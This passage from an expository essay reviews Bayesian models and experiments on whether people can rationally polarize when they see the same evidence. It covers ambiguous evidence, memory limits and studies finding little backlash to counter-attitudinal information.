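In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky looked for this pattern in people's responses to messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. They fitted a Bayesian network to people's answers and found that support for free markets significantly influenced both beliefs about climate change and trust in climate scientists. A small number of American conservatives shifted their beliefs away from the message. In the fitted network, the cause was active distrust of climate scientists.

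The word "active" matters because doubting that scientists know much would only weaken the effect of a consensus message. The effect reverses only if a person thinks scientists' agreement is a sign that the claim is false, as in the last row of the table. The network can explain why someone with that level of distrust would move away from the consensus, but it doesn't show that the distrust was reasonable.

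### Polarizing on two issues at once

In all these examples, people disagree about one question because they are unsure about another, such as who is playing white. James Andreoni and Tymofiy Mylovanov had made a similar point in 2012 with a simple theoretical example and an experiment. Rational polarization doesn't always need such a side issue, despite the impression this work gave. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2026) shows that two people can polarize on every issue they are considering.

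In Danenberg's example, two people are unsure whether the best economic policy is liberal or conservative, and they are also unsure about immigration policy. They then learn only that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative.

| Best policies | First person before | First person after | Second person before | Second person after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
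| Liberal on economics only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

The first person starts with a probability of 5/8 that the liberal economic policy is best (3/8 + 1/4) and ends with 3/4. The second person starts at 3/8 and ends at 1/4. The same happens on immigration. Both people move further from 1/2 because the news ruled out the mixed combinations, which had kept their probabilities closer to it.

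This might happen in politics if people come to see certain combinations of views as inconsistent, such as Marxism about economics and strict traditionalism about society. Danenberg doesn't try to explain where such beliefs come from or judge whether they are true.

Danenberg also works out which kinds of evidence can keep two people polarized on both issues, however much of it they see. Suppose each issue has a range of positions from most liberal to most conservative, and the evidence leaves some combinations possible and excludes others. It must meet three conditions:

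- On each issue, both extreme positions appear somewhere among the combinations that remain, and also somewhere among those excluded.
- The evidence does not point decisively toward the liberal end overall or the conservative end overall.
- It does not systematically pair liberal positions on one issue with conservative positions on the other.

If each issue has only two positions, only the kind of evidence in the example meets the conditions. With more positions, people can polarize without their views on the two issues becoming more aligned, for instance if they learn only that the two most extreme combinations are wrong. Evidence that meets the conditions would polarize people with certain priors, but others might still move closer together.

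Because of the second condition, evidence that clearly favors one side can't keep people polarized in this way. Danenberg compares this with balanced news coverage and cites the tobacco industry, which used broadcasters' duty to present both sides to prolong the argument over smoking.

### What Bayes' rule forbids

Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that, under a demanding definition of polarization, rational people can't polarize when they are placing the answer to one question on a single ordered scale and agree on how probable the evidence is under each answer. Under that definition, a person's opinion moves up only if the probability they give to the answer being above each point on the scale rises or stays the same, and rises for at least one point.

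Danenberg sketches the proof. A person's probability for an answer rises if the evidence is more probable under that answer than the person expected overall. If the person with the lower opinion moves down and the person with the higher opinion moves up, the lower person's probability for the lowest answer can't fall, and the higher person's can't rise. That is possible only if the higher person expected the evidence at least as much as the lower person did. The same reasoning about the highest answer shows that the lower person expected it at least as much as the higher person did. So they expected it equally, and neither changes their probability for the lowest or highest answer. Repeating the argument for the answers in between shows that none of their probabilities change.

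The death-penalty reading with four strengths doesn't break this rule. Alice becomes more confident that the effect is very strong, but her probability that it is very weak also rises, from 0.10 to 0.13. So her opinion hasn't moved up in Baliga and colleagues' sense, even though her average estimate has. A researcher who recorded only a yes-or-no belief or an average rating would count her and Bob as polarized.

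Danenberg extends the impossibility result to several issues. Rational people can move apart on each issue separately, but not on every question about combinations of issues. In the two-policy example, both people double their probability that the liberal policies are best on both issues, and also double their probability that the conservative policies are. Surveys usually cover one issue at a time, so they could show polarization even among perfectly rational people. If opponents also moved apart on all the combinations, their polarization would be harder to explain without bias.

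The more likely this kind of polarization is, the less it can drive people apart. Danenberg gives an example of this tradeoff in which both people think beforehand that they will probably polarize.

Other models include many linked beliefs at once. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, describe one that Freeborn developed, in which people share the same network and see the same evidence but differ in background beliefs, such as their worldview or their trust in institutions. Their overall pictures of the world get closer together, yet their opinions on particular questions can move apart, and the population can split into factions that disagree on many questions at once. (The first part can't hold in every case. In Danenberg's example, the two people's largest disagreement over any question about the policies doubles from 1/4 to 1/2.)

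Freeborn and colleagues illustrate the puzzle with the 2018 Senate testimony of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh. Before the hearing, 32% of Americans in one poll believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Days later, 45% believed Ford, 33% believed Kavanaugh and 22% were unsure. By then, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Freeborn's model is one possible explanation, but the polls can't confirm it because people also heard days of partisan commentary, and most of the change in the totals came from people who had been undecided.

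### Why endless evidence may not help

Blackwell and Dubins' theorem covers only forecasts of future evidence, and people can agree on those forecasts while disagreeing about what the evidence means. So the theorem does not show that such disagreements are temporary, although it seems to.

Suppose the two people who started at 0.6 and 0.4, and trusted a source at 0.8 and 0.3, now receive endless independent reports from it, and 90% say the claim is true. An unreliable source here usually reports the opposite of the truth, so there are two possible explanations: either the claim is true and the source is reliable, or the claim is false and the source is unreliable. More reports can't settle which is right. The first person gave these explanations prior probabilities of 0.48 and 0.08, and so ends at 0.86 for the claim. The second gave them 0.12 and 0.42, and ends at 0.22. They now agree on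 how likely the next report is to support the claim, but they are further apart on the claim itself than they were after one report.

If an unreliable source produced only noise, the same reports would make both people practically certain of the claim. Noise would split the reports about evenly, so a 90% majority could come only from a reliable source reporting the truth. Danenberg explains that people who give every possibility some chance stay divided only if at least one false possibility would produce exactly the same evidence as the truth.

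The example relies on people having serious doubts about the source, but small doubts can be enough. Danenberg reports that Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz proved in 2016 that people who are almost sure how to interpret the evidence can still disagree substantially after seeing an infinite amount of it. Nielsen and Stewart likewise conclude that rational people can polarize even if their shared evidence keeps growing forever. Neither result contradicts Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, given its limits.

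### From pairs to whole populations

The argument so far covers only two people with conveniently chosen beliefs. Benoît and Dubra also try to explain population polarization, in which supporters as a group react one way and opponents the other.

Their explanation is that people's responses to earlier evidence have already sorted them by how they interpret it. They illustrate this with a 1991 experiment on nuclear deterrence by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which participants read about a false alarm that put American forces on alert for three minutes before officials caught the error. Someone who thinks safeguards matter most will find the incident reassuring, while someone who thinks the initial failure matters most will find it alarming. Most participants had already heard of it. Those who still thought deterrence was safe were probably the ones who cared most about safeguards, which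 would explain why more details about working safeguards reassured them further.

Benoît and Dubra also give a numerical example about the death penalty. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it deters murder. If it does, it prevents one in ten of the increases in murder that would otherwise have happened. The side question is why places adopt the death penalty. If they adopt it because murder is rising, the murder rate would have gone up without it in 80% of them, compared with only 10% if they adopt it for unrelated political reasons.

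A study then finds that murder rose in one place that adopted the death penalty and fell in another. This supports deterrence if places adopt the death penalty because murder is rising, since you would have expected more increases. It counts against deterrence if they adopt it for political reasons, since you would have expected fewer. Suppose two people have different experience of why places adopt the death penalty. One thinks there is a 17.1% probability that rising murder is the reason, and the other thinks it is 1.3%.

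| Probability that the death penalty deters murder | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After the first mixed study | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| After a second, similar study | 53.0% | 46.2% |

The first study sorts people, and the second drives them further apart by moving everyone above 48.5% up slightly and everyone below it down slightly.

Benoît and Dubra prove that this can happen among people who have all seen the same earlier evidence only if two conditions hold. Whether the new evidence is good or bad news must depend on the answer to the side question, and the meaning of the earlier evidence must have depended on that answer in the same way. If the second study had instead found that murder rose in both places, the two people in the table would still have moved apart slightly, to 50.2% and 47.7%. But the population would not have polarized, because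 people above 51% and people below 47% would all have become less confident in deterrence.

It follows that a mixed set of unfamiliar arguments should not polarize a population, because people's existing opinions don't predict how they will react. Biased reasoning doesn't obviously imply this. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 1993. Participants polarized on capital punishment, but on affirmative action, where the arguments may have been less familiar, shifts toward and away from extreme views cancelled out. Benoît and Dubra also predict more polarization among experts and people with strong opinions, which some experiments have found and at least one has not. They warn against making too much of these results, since the experiments weren't designed to test their theory.

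If this is right, giving people more studies of murder rates may be a poor way to settle an argument about deterrence. Helping them first agree on why places adopt the death penalty might work better.

### Does this only move the irrationality?

A skeptic could accept all the mathematics and still doubt that the divergence is rational. If Alice updates correctly but has no good reason for her view of the experts, the irrationality lies in her background beliefs rather than in her response to the evidence.

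Benoît and Dubra offer one reply in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016), an earlier draft of their work. They point out that polarization experiments test how people respond to known evidence, not whether their initial beliefs are rational. Experimenters usually can't judge those beliefs because they don't know what evidence people have already seen. If a rational person could respond to the known evidence in the same way, the experiment hasn't shown bias, whether or not the participants' initial beliefs were rational.

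Benoît and Dubra's death-penalty example also goes further, because it doesn't assume different priors. Everyone begins with the same beliefs about deterrence and about the reasons for adopting the death penalty, then comes to differ through private experience rather than unexplained prejudice. In this model, people eventually agree on the truth if they keep receiving independent evidence, but before then a new mixed study can still polarize those with the strongest opinions.

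This shows that reasonable people could acquire such background beliefs, but not that real people did. On Plous's account, people who already liked nuclear deterrence decided that safeguards mattered most because that protected their opinion. Both accounts predict that supporters will emphasize safeguards and find the false alarm reassuring. The skeptic's objection is therefore strongest when the background belief is suspiciously convenient, such as distrust of only those scientists whose findings are unwelcome.

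Jern and colleagues argue that some patterns of belief can't be rational on any assumptions. This is their reply to the worry that, with enough freedom to invent background beliefs, anyone could make any response look rational. Their example is a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin is red, black or green. If red is evidence for the theory, some other result must be evidence against it. A person can also go wrong by ignoring an unwelcome study completely, when Bayes' rule would only reduce its weight.

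Predictability sets another limit. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* points out that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, no difference in background beliefs or trust can make it rational for people to polarize in a way they could have predicted.

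## The case that some predictable divergence is rational

The rule behind this limit is the martingale property. A person's probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose someone is about to learn whether E is true. For any claim q,

expected posterior = P(E) × P(q given E) + P(not E) × P(q given not E)

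= P(q and E) + P(q and not E) = P(q)

In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time. The next toss has a 60% chance of landing heads. Heads would lower the probability that the coin is fair to about 0.417, and tails would raise it to 0.625. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as the initial probability.

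People can still think their credence is more likely to rise than fall, but they can't expect it to rise on average. Someone at 0.5 might see a 90% chance of rising to 0.55, as long as they see a 10% chance of falling to 0.05.

The two doctors with the cholesterol test follow this rule. The high reading drove them apart, but a normal reading would have moved each doctor's opinion in the opposite direction, and they didn't know which result they would get. Dorst points out that only someone who knew more than they did could have predicted their polarization.

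Yet people can often predict which way their own beliefs will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between graduate school at Oxford and at Harvard. He had no view on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford thought there was and most at Harvard thought there wasn't, so he could foresee how each choice would affect his view. Choosing Oxford was no evidence that the distinction was real or that it wasn't. If Cohen expected to become more confident there that it was real, he violated the martingale property.

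Dorst also tries to prove that such violations are common. Nathan, who is new to politics, thinks there is a 50% chance that abortion is wrong and a 50% chance that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between the two claims. He therefore thinks there is a 50% chance that they are both true or both false. But he knows that he will probably become a Republican who accepts both or a Democrat who rejects both. If he gives each outcome a 40% chance, and either would make him at least 70% sure of his party's pair of answers, then the probability he should expect to give "both or neither" later is, on average, at least 56%.

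The argument is weaker if Nathan does see a connection between the issues. Suppose he is certain that one party is right about both but doesn't know which. He can then rationally expect his opinions to move together, because his probability for "both or neither" is already 1. Dorst's more general version allows for some connection, but it assumes that Nathan doesn't expect the statistical link between the two claims to weaken as he learns. In this case it would weaken, because once he is sure of both answers, no shared uncertainty is left.

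### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst disagrees with the many psychologists who would say that Cohen and Nathan are simply being irrational. He starts from a common test of a rational update, which is that the person should expect beforehand that it will make their beliefs more accurate and their decisions better. He proves that updates passing this test must obey the martingale property if people can always be certain what their evidence makes it rational to believe, but he thinks they often can't. He calls evidence ambiguous when a person should be unsure how confident it ought to make them.

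His example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether the blanks in a string such as P_A_ET can be filled to make a word (here, "planet"). She sees a string with a solution if a fair coin landed heads and one without a solution if it landed tails, so her probability for a solution is also her probability for heads. If there is a solution, she has an even chance of finding it.

| What happens | Chance | Probability of heads, standard Bayesian | Probability of heads, Dorst's model |
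|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted average | | 1/2 | 7/12 (about 0.58) |

A standard Bayesian learns only whether the search succeeded. The search has a 3/4 chance of failing, and a third of that chance comes from missed words, so after a failure the probability that there is a word is 1/3. In Dorst's model, Haley is also sensitive to whether the string looks like a word. If it does, she should raise her probability that there is a word to 2/3. But she can't tell for certain what impression she has received, so even when she does, she is only two-thirds sure that 2/3 is the right response.

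The probabilities in the last column are never further from the truth than the standard ones, and they are closer when Haley misses a word. She should therefore prefer to update that way, even though she can foresee that her average probability for heads will rise from 0.50 to 0.58. The average rises because a word tends to raise her probability a lot, while the absence of one lowers it only a little.

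### How small drifts add up

Suppose Haley does 100 of these puzzles, each with its own coin. In a typical run, she finds 25 words, misses 25, and sees 50 strings that have no solution. Her probabilities for heads average 58%, which makes her about 97% sure that more than half the coins landed heads, though exactly half did. Thomas sees strings that have solutions only when the same coins land tails, and he becomes just as sure that more than half landed tails.

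Dorst admits that this step needs a weaker standard of rationality. If Haley starts near 50% and expects to end up at 97%, she must also expect her later confidence to be misplaced much of the time, so she can't think the whole series will make her more accurate. He requires only that she expect each step, when she takes it, to make her more accurate about the question she cares about, how the coins landed. Between puzzles she forgets the letters but keeps her probability. She can no longer wonder whether the string looked like a word, and the next puzzle again seems worth doing.

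According to Dorst, Haley doesn't correct for the drift she saw coming because she doesn't know which of the 100 probabilities to lower, and should expect lowering any one of them to make her less accurate. Still, it would be strange for expertise to leave her nearly certain of a claim about fair coins because of a procedure she knew would have that effect. Dorst concedes that some readers will stop here and accept only the smaller drift from a single puzzle. He also conjectures that predictable polarization would disappear if each step had to improve her beliefs about what it is rational to think, as well as her beliefs about the coins.

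Looking for a flaw in a study is the political equivalent of looking for a word. Dorst told MIT News that finding a flaw gives clear evidence against the study, while failing to find one can leave a reader unsure what to think. In one of his examples, a person who is 25% confident that guns increase safety examines a study that supports that claim. Their confidence falls to 20% if they find a flaw and to about 23% if they miss one, and it rises to about 27% if there is none. On average, it ends up at 24.2%. The drop is tiny, but such drops can add up over many studies.

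The students in Taber and Lodge's study spent most of their effort attacking arguments they disliked. Dorst thinks even this can be reasonable, because people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own side and so expect to learn more from examining them. In his simulations, two groups with opposite skills each chose the study they expected to learn the most from, and their opinions diverged.

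### The word-search experiment

Dorst recruited 250 people online and kept the 225 who passed his attention checks. Everyone judged four coin tosses. Half did word puzzles whose strings had a solution only after heads (as for Haley) or only after tails (as for Thomas). The other half saw a marble from an urn. For those in Haley's position, the urn held one black marble and one of another color after heads, and no black marbles after tails. A black marble therefore proved heads, and any other color was weak evidence for tails. The odds match those of the standard Bayesian's word puzzle, but a marble is much easier to interpret.

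| Average probability of heads afterwards | Strong evidence possible only after heads | Strong evidence possible only after tails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The puzzles drove people apart much more than the marbles did, and on average they also brought people's beliefs closer to the truth. This is good evidence that the drift happens. The evidence for Dorst's explanation of it is weaker. If people pick up on subtle hints, those who fail to find a word should be more confident that one exists when it does than when it doesn't. Their confidence was 42% when there was a word and 39% when there wasn't, a difference that could easily have been chance. The difference was larger and statistically significant when he treated people as having found a word only if they reported 100% confidence, but he hadn't planned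 that analysis.

People who saw a string without a solution also stayed close to 50% on average, whereas the model predicts a drop to 33%. They may have overestimated how often they miss words. Dorst could reply that the evidence is ambiguous because it is hard to know how often you miss words. The experiment can't show whether staying near 50% was a reasonable response to that difficulty or a mistake.

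### The Bayesian objection

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard view. On that view, Haley should start the puzzle with a probability for every combination of what she might observe and whether there is a word. Her observations can include a vague feeling that the string looks like a word. Bayes' rule then gives one answer for each observation, and the average of those answers, weighted by how likely each observation is, can't drift from her starting probability. The post accepts that real people can't keep track of so many probabilities and so may well drift, but it treats the drift as a sign that their reasoning has fallen short.

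Dorst had already answered a version of this objection, which assumes that if Haley can respond to a difference between two situations, she can also tell for certain which one she is in. He rejects that assumption and compares her to a humble person who doesn't know that they are humble. His critics deny that she could rationally respond to a hint without being able to say what she had observed. The paper *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives them some indirect support by arguing that if we treat our own reasoning like any other instrument, we can't make coherent sense of rational uncertainty about what rationality requires.

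A commenter on the LessWrong post tried to turn the drift into a sure profit. Using Haley's numbers, a buyer would pay her $0.50 now for a bet on heads and an expected $0.42 after the puzzle for a bet on tails. One of the two bets must pay $1. But $0.42 is only an average. If there is no word, Haley will want about $0.67 for the tails bet, and the buyer will have paid $1.17 to win $1. The buyer could lock in the profit only if Haley agreed to the $0.42 price now, and she has no reason to, because she now thinks a bet on tails is worth $0.50.

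So the plan passes the usual test of rational betting, because it doesn't guarantee Haley a loss. But someone who could always buy tails at whatever price she thought fair after the puzzle would make about eight cents per bet on average. Dorst's proof that she is safe from a guaranteed loss covers bets whose terms don't depend on her state of mind.

I think the critics are right about an ideal reasoner with unlimited introspection. It is harder to say whether that is the right standard for a person with seven seconds to judge a string of letters, and the mathematics doesn't settle it.

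### Remembering the interpretation but not the signal

A simpler explanation for drift is that people can't remember everything. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson 2017; journal version 2019) describes people who receive signals that favor A, favor B or are unclear. They read each unclear signal as favoring whichever side they already think more likely, then remember that reading and forget that the signal was unclear.

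For example, suppose clear signals are right two-thirds of the time, so each one doubles or halves the odds. Two people see the same twelve signals, of which three favor A, two favor B and seven are unclear. In the order that Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2013), in *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence*, use, the results are as follows:

| Probability of A | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
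| At the start | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After twelve signals, with perfect memory | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| After twelve signals, remembering only interpretations | 0.999 | 0.005 |

If both people had perfect memory, they would ignore the unclear signals, because these are equally common whether A or B is true. They would know exactly how to respond, so these signals are not ambiguous in Dorst's sense.

Fryer and colleagues' model is mathematically close to Rabin and Schrag's, in which people misread contrary evidence, but it adds a reason for the misreading. People often have to act on an unclear signal at once, for instance by deciding whether a remark was hostile, and the more likely reading is then the best guess. Fryer and colleagues prove that always choosing the more likely reading is close to the best policy for someone who cares mainly about the near future or is already almost certain. A more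 patient person would do better to interpret unclear signals at random for a while and trust their own leaning only later.

The 2013 version calls these people rational but limited by memory, while the later one calls their behavior a form of bounded rationality. The later description seems fairer, because the model works only if people also forget their own habit. Fryer and colleagues note that someone could correct for the habit's effect just by knowing how often they had read unclear signals as favoring A.

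To test the model, Fryer and colleagues asked 608 people online to read six summaries of real research on climate change and six on the death penalty. Participants rated what each summary showed, and gave their own opinion before and after each set, on scales from −8 to 8. Their prior opinions affected their ratings only slightly. A one-point difference in prior opinion was associated with a difference of 0.05 to 0.13 points in the rating.

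The paper's headline result is that over half of the participants moved away from the average opinion on at least one of the two topics. On each topic alone, the figure was 33%, and some people would move away from the average just because they don't answer a 17-point scale the same way twice. Opinions became significantly more spread out on climate change but not on the death penalty.

Two findings don't fit the model well. Prior opinions affected ratings of the clear summaries about as much as ratings of the unclear ones. People also seemed to exaggerate evidence they agreed with, while reading contrary evidence fairly accurately. Fryer and colleagues say their model can't explain this second pattern, but warn that the sample may have been too small to establish it.

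### Forgetting the reasons that don't fit

In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2019) simulated groups of people who share reasons but can each remember only a limited number. Groups tended to split into opposing camps if each person, once their memory was full, dropped the weakest reason that conflicted with their overall view.

An invented example shows why. Ana and Ben can each remember only three reasons. Ana has two in favor of a policy, with strengths 5 and 2, and one against it with strength 4, for a total of +3. Ben has the mirror image, for a total of −3. They both hear a new reason in favor and then a new reason against, each with strength 1. Ana drops her strong opposing reason to make room for the first and discards the second, which leaves her at +8. Ben discards the first and drops his strong opposing reason to make room for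 the second, which leaves him at −8. If they had always dropped their weakest reason, whichever side it was on, they would have stayed at +3 and −3.

Singer and colleagues argue that it is rational for people with limited memories to drop reasons that don't fit their view. The argument has some merit, because if most of your evidence points one way, the exceptions are more likely to be misleading. But Ana dropped a reason of strength 4 to keep one of strength 1, and she could have kept a fairer record in the same amount of memory. Dorst objects that in all such models, including Fryer and colleagues', people lose information about the very question on which they polarize. Haley, by contrast, forgets only the letters, and forgetting them doesn't change her beliefs about the coins.

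## The case that people mostly move in the same direction

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that information nearly always moves opposed groups in the same direction and by about the same amount. He thinks shared evidence rarely drives people apart, while the explanations so far all start from the idea that it does.

The strong form of Coppock's thesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He admits that this is false, because large experiments sometimes show one group moving further than another. The weak form is that there is no backlash (also called backfire), where the same information persuades one group and pushes another the opposite way. He allows for exceptions to this too, and claims only that they are rare.

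The thesis covers facts and arguments meant to move opinion in a particular direction. It does not cover group cues (messages about which groups support a policy), which Coppock agrees often divide people. For example, when voters learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats like it less.

He illustrates the thesis with an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal, in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave the piece to some people and nothing to others, then asked everyone to rate a flat tax from 1 to 7. The participants were 860 people recruited online and 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers and journalists.

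| Increase in support for a flat tax | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online sample, immediately | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Online sample, ten days later | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Policy professionals, immediately | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Policy professionals, ten days later | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Every figure is positive, so there is no sign of backlash. But Republicans already liked the flat tax more, and in the online sample they moved about twice as far. The parties in that sample had been a little over one point apart, and the article widened the gap by about 0.6.

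### Three experiments on backlash

For *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that measured people's opinions directly and randomly varied what they saw.

The first experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. Some people saw a made-up study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer shootings, some saw a version in which those states had more, and some saw neither. Neither version changed people's views on specific gun policies much. On a simple question about stricter laws, the unfavorable version cut support by 7 percentage points among people who had favored them and by 3 points among people who hadn't, though the 3-point drop could easily be chance. This is a fairly weak test of whether people move in the same direction,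 because their views hardly moved.

The second experiment had clearer effects. Guess and Coppock showed 1,169 people two videos about the minimum wage, then asked what the federal minimum should be. Compared with seeing one video on each side, seeing two in favor of an increase raised the figure people named by $1.40 among initial supporters and $0.60 among initial opponents. Seeing two against an increase lowered it by $1.70 among supporters and $0.70 among opponents.

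In the third, 686 people each read two studies of the death penalty. A study could find that the death penalty reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that there is no clear pattern. Whichever side they started on, people who read two studies finding that it reduces crime believed in deterrence more than people who read two finding that it increases crime, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their attitudes to the death penalty moved less evenly, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

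Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock calculate that a result this lopsided would almost never happen if the signs were random. The calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the estimates as independent, although many come from the same people answering related questions. The later *Errata* corrected several figures without changing the conclusion.

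Guess and Coppock point out that these are averages, so some individuals may still have moved against the evidence. They looked for backlash among people with extreme views, partisans and people who cared a lot about gun control. The only hint of it came from people who thought gun control was unimportant, the opposite of what theories of motivated reasoning predict. That hint disappeared once they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

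### Repeating the 1979 experiment

One group in the death-penalty experiment read one study on each side, as the Stanford students had in 1979. With these 118 people, Guess and Coppock got the same results as Lord and colleagues. Supporters of capital punishment rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points higher for quality than the anti-deterrence study, while opponents rated it 2.8 points lower. Supporters also reported moving 2.6 points toward capital punishment and opponents 3.1 points away from it, which are larger shifts than those in 1979.

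Guess and Coppock still reject the original conclusion. Every student in the 1979 study read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no control group to show its effect. When Guess and Coppock compared people randomly given different mixtures, they found that both sides had moved toward the evidence, even when they measured change by people's own reports.

That comparison shows that favorable studies move both sides up relative to unfavorable ones, but belief polarization is about what happens when both sides see the same mixture. A closer test, which Guess and Coppock's tables allow, is to compare people who saw a mixture with people who saw nothing relevant. On both topics, the mixture moved the two sides in the same direction. People who watched one minimum-wage video on each side wanted a higher minimum wage than people who watched neutral videos, by $0.49 among supporters and $0.60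 among opponents. People who read one death-penalty study on each side believed in deterrence slightly more than people who read two inconclusive studies, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, though only the second difference was statistically significant.

In the minimum-wage data, people's preferred wages were much more spread out after one of the mixed pairs of videos than after the neutral videos, with a standard deviation of $4.28 compared with $2.77. Backlash among some viewers would produce this, but so would some viewers moving further than others in the expected direction, and Guess and Coppock can't tell which happened.

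### The search for backfire

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already questioned how common polarization is after mixed evidence. They argued that researchers were combining two kinds of change. They counted a move from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarization, and called a move from neutral to moderate "articulating a position". They found that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.

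They also offered evidence that having to think about the topic changes people's attitudes in these experiments more than the new evidence does. If they are right, researchers who run an experiment without a control group could easily mistake an effect of thinking for an effect of the evidence.

Other researchers have looked for backfire when people are told that something they believe is false. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had strengthened it among some conservatives. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. According to *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024), they tested 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people and failed to reproduce it. Guess and Coppock describe an earlier version of this work, which covered 36 corrections and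 found backfire for only one.

Two studies also found a backfire effect with vaccines, in which correcting myths made wary people less willing to get vaccinated, but a direct replication of the second study in 2017 did not find it. A 2020 review by Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues left three possibilities open: the effect may be hard to produce in whole groups, may depend heavily on the particular claim, person or situation, or may not exist.

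### Arguments about the issues people care about most

Defenders of the theory of motivated reasoning can reasonably reply that people may resist evidence only when it threatens something they care about. Few people feel strongly about the minimum wage, and even ten days after a massacre, not everyone feels strongly about gun control.

Velez and Liu designed five experiments to meet this objection. They asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and to state their position in a sentence. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (GPT-3.5 in the last three experiments) turned the sentence into a survey question and wrote arguments for and against the position. Someone who strongly supported universal healthcare might read that it would mean long waits for non-urgent treatment. The answers covered 66 topics, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

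These attitudes did seem strong. In the first experiment, people's average certainty was 97 out of 100. In the second, 76% had held their position for more than four years, and 81% gave exactly the same rating a week later, compared with 44% for an issue they cared less about.

In the first two experiments, people read four short arguments that were all for their position, all against it, or evenly split, and wrote down their thoughts on each. Velez and Liu even told some of them not to worry about accuracy and to focus on what the arguments meant to them, given their beliefs. The third experiment replaced the short arguments with a paragraph of passionate but civil disagreement, and gave a control group an unrelated news item.

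None of the three experiments produced polarization, but their scales couldn't show whether people who had already given the highest possible rating became more extreme. So Velez and Liu developed two new scales for the last two experiments. Attitude defense measured how willing people were to defend their position in settings such as a public interview, and attitude extremity measured the sacrifices they would make for it. Velez and Liu also had GPT-3.5 write hostile replies. For example, a supporter of free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts.

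| Experiment | Opposing material | Effect on people's core issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,782 people) | Short, neutral arguments | No change in attitude strength; certainty fell slightly in one condition |
| 2 (1,137 people) | Short, neutral arguments | No change in attitude strength; certainty fell slightly |
| 3 (2,000 recruited) | Civil paragraph | Attitude strength fell by 0.51 on a 7-point scale |
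| 4 (2,017 recruited) | Hostile paragraph | Defense rose by 0.19 and extremity by 0.18 |
| 5 (1,922 people) | Civil paragraph | Defense fell by 0.22; no clear change in extremity (+0.09) |
| 5 (same sample) | Hostile paragraph | No clear change in defense (−0.02); extremity rose by 0.20 |

In the third experiment, the politically knowledgeable gave more ground than anyone else. Taber and Lodge's account predicts the opposite.

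Velez and Liu conclude that attitudes harden only when arguments are vitriolic, but the evidence is suggestive and a bit thinner than they imply. The hostile paragraph raised both extremity and attitude defense in the fourth experiment but only extremity in the fifth. Its effect on extremity in the fifth (0.20) was not clearly larger than the civil paragraph's (0.09), given the margins of error. The two paragraphs differed more clearly on attitude defense, which the civil one reduced and the hostile one did not. The results are therefore at least as good evidence that abuse stops an argument from persuading as that it makes the argument backfire.

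It is also unclear whether the people who hardened became more confident that they were right. Someone who has just been insulted may be more willing to make sacrifices for a cause without having changed their mind about it. Velez and Liu make a similar suggestion, that people may respond to aggression with aggression.

### What parallel updating leaves open

Coppock told the Yale Alumni Magazine that two groups that move in parallel "will still disagree". In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of his book, the political scientist Diana Mutz asked him how people could ever reach a consensus this way. Another participant, Andrew Little, pointed out that mathematical results about consensus usually concern facts. Coppock mostly studies opinions about policy, and people with different values could agree on every relevant fact and still want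 different policies.

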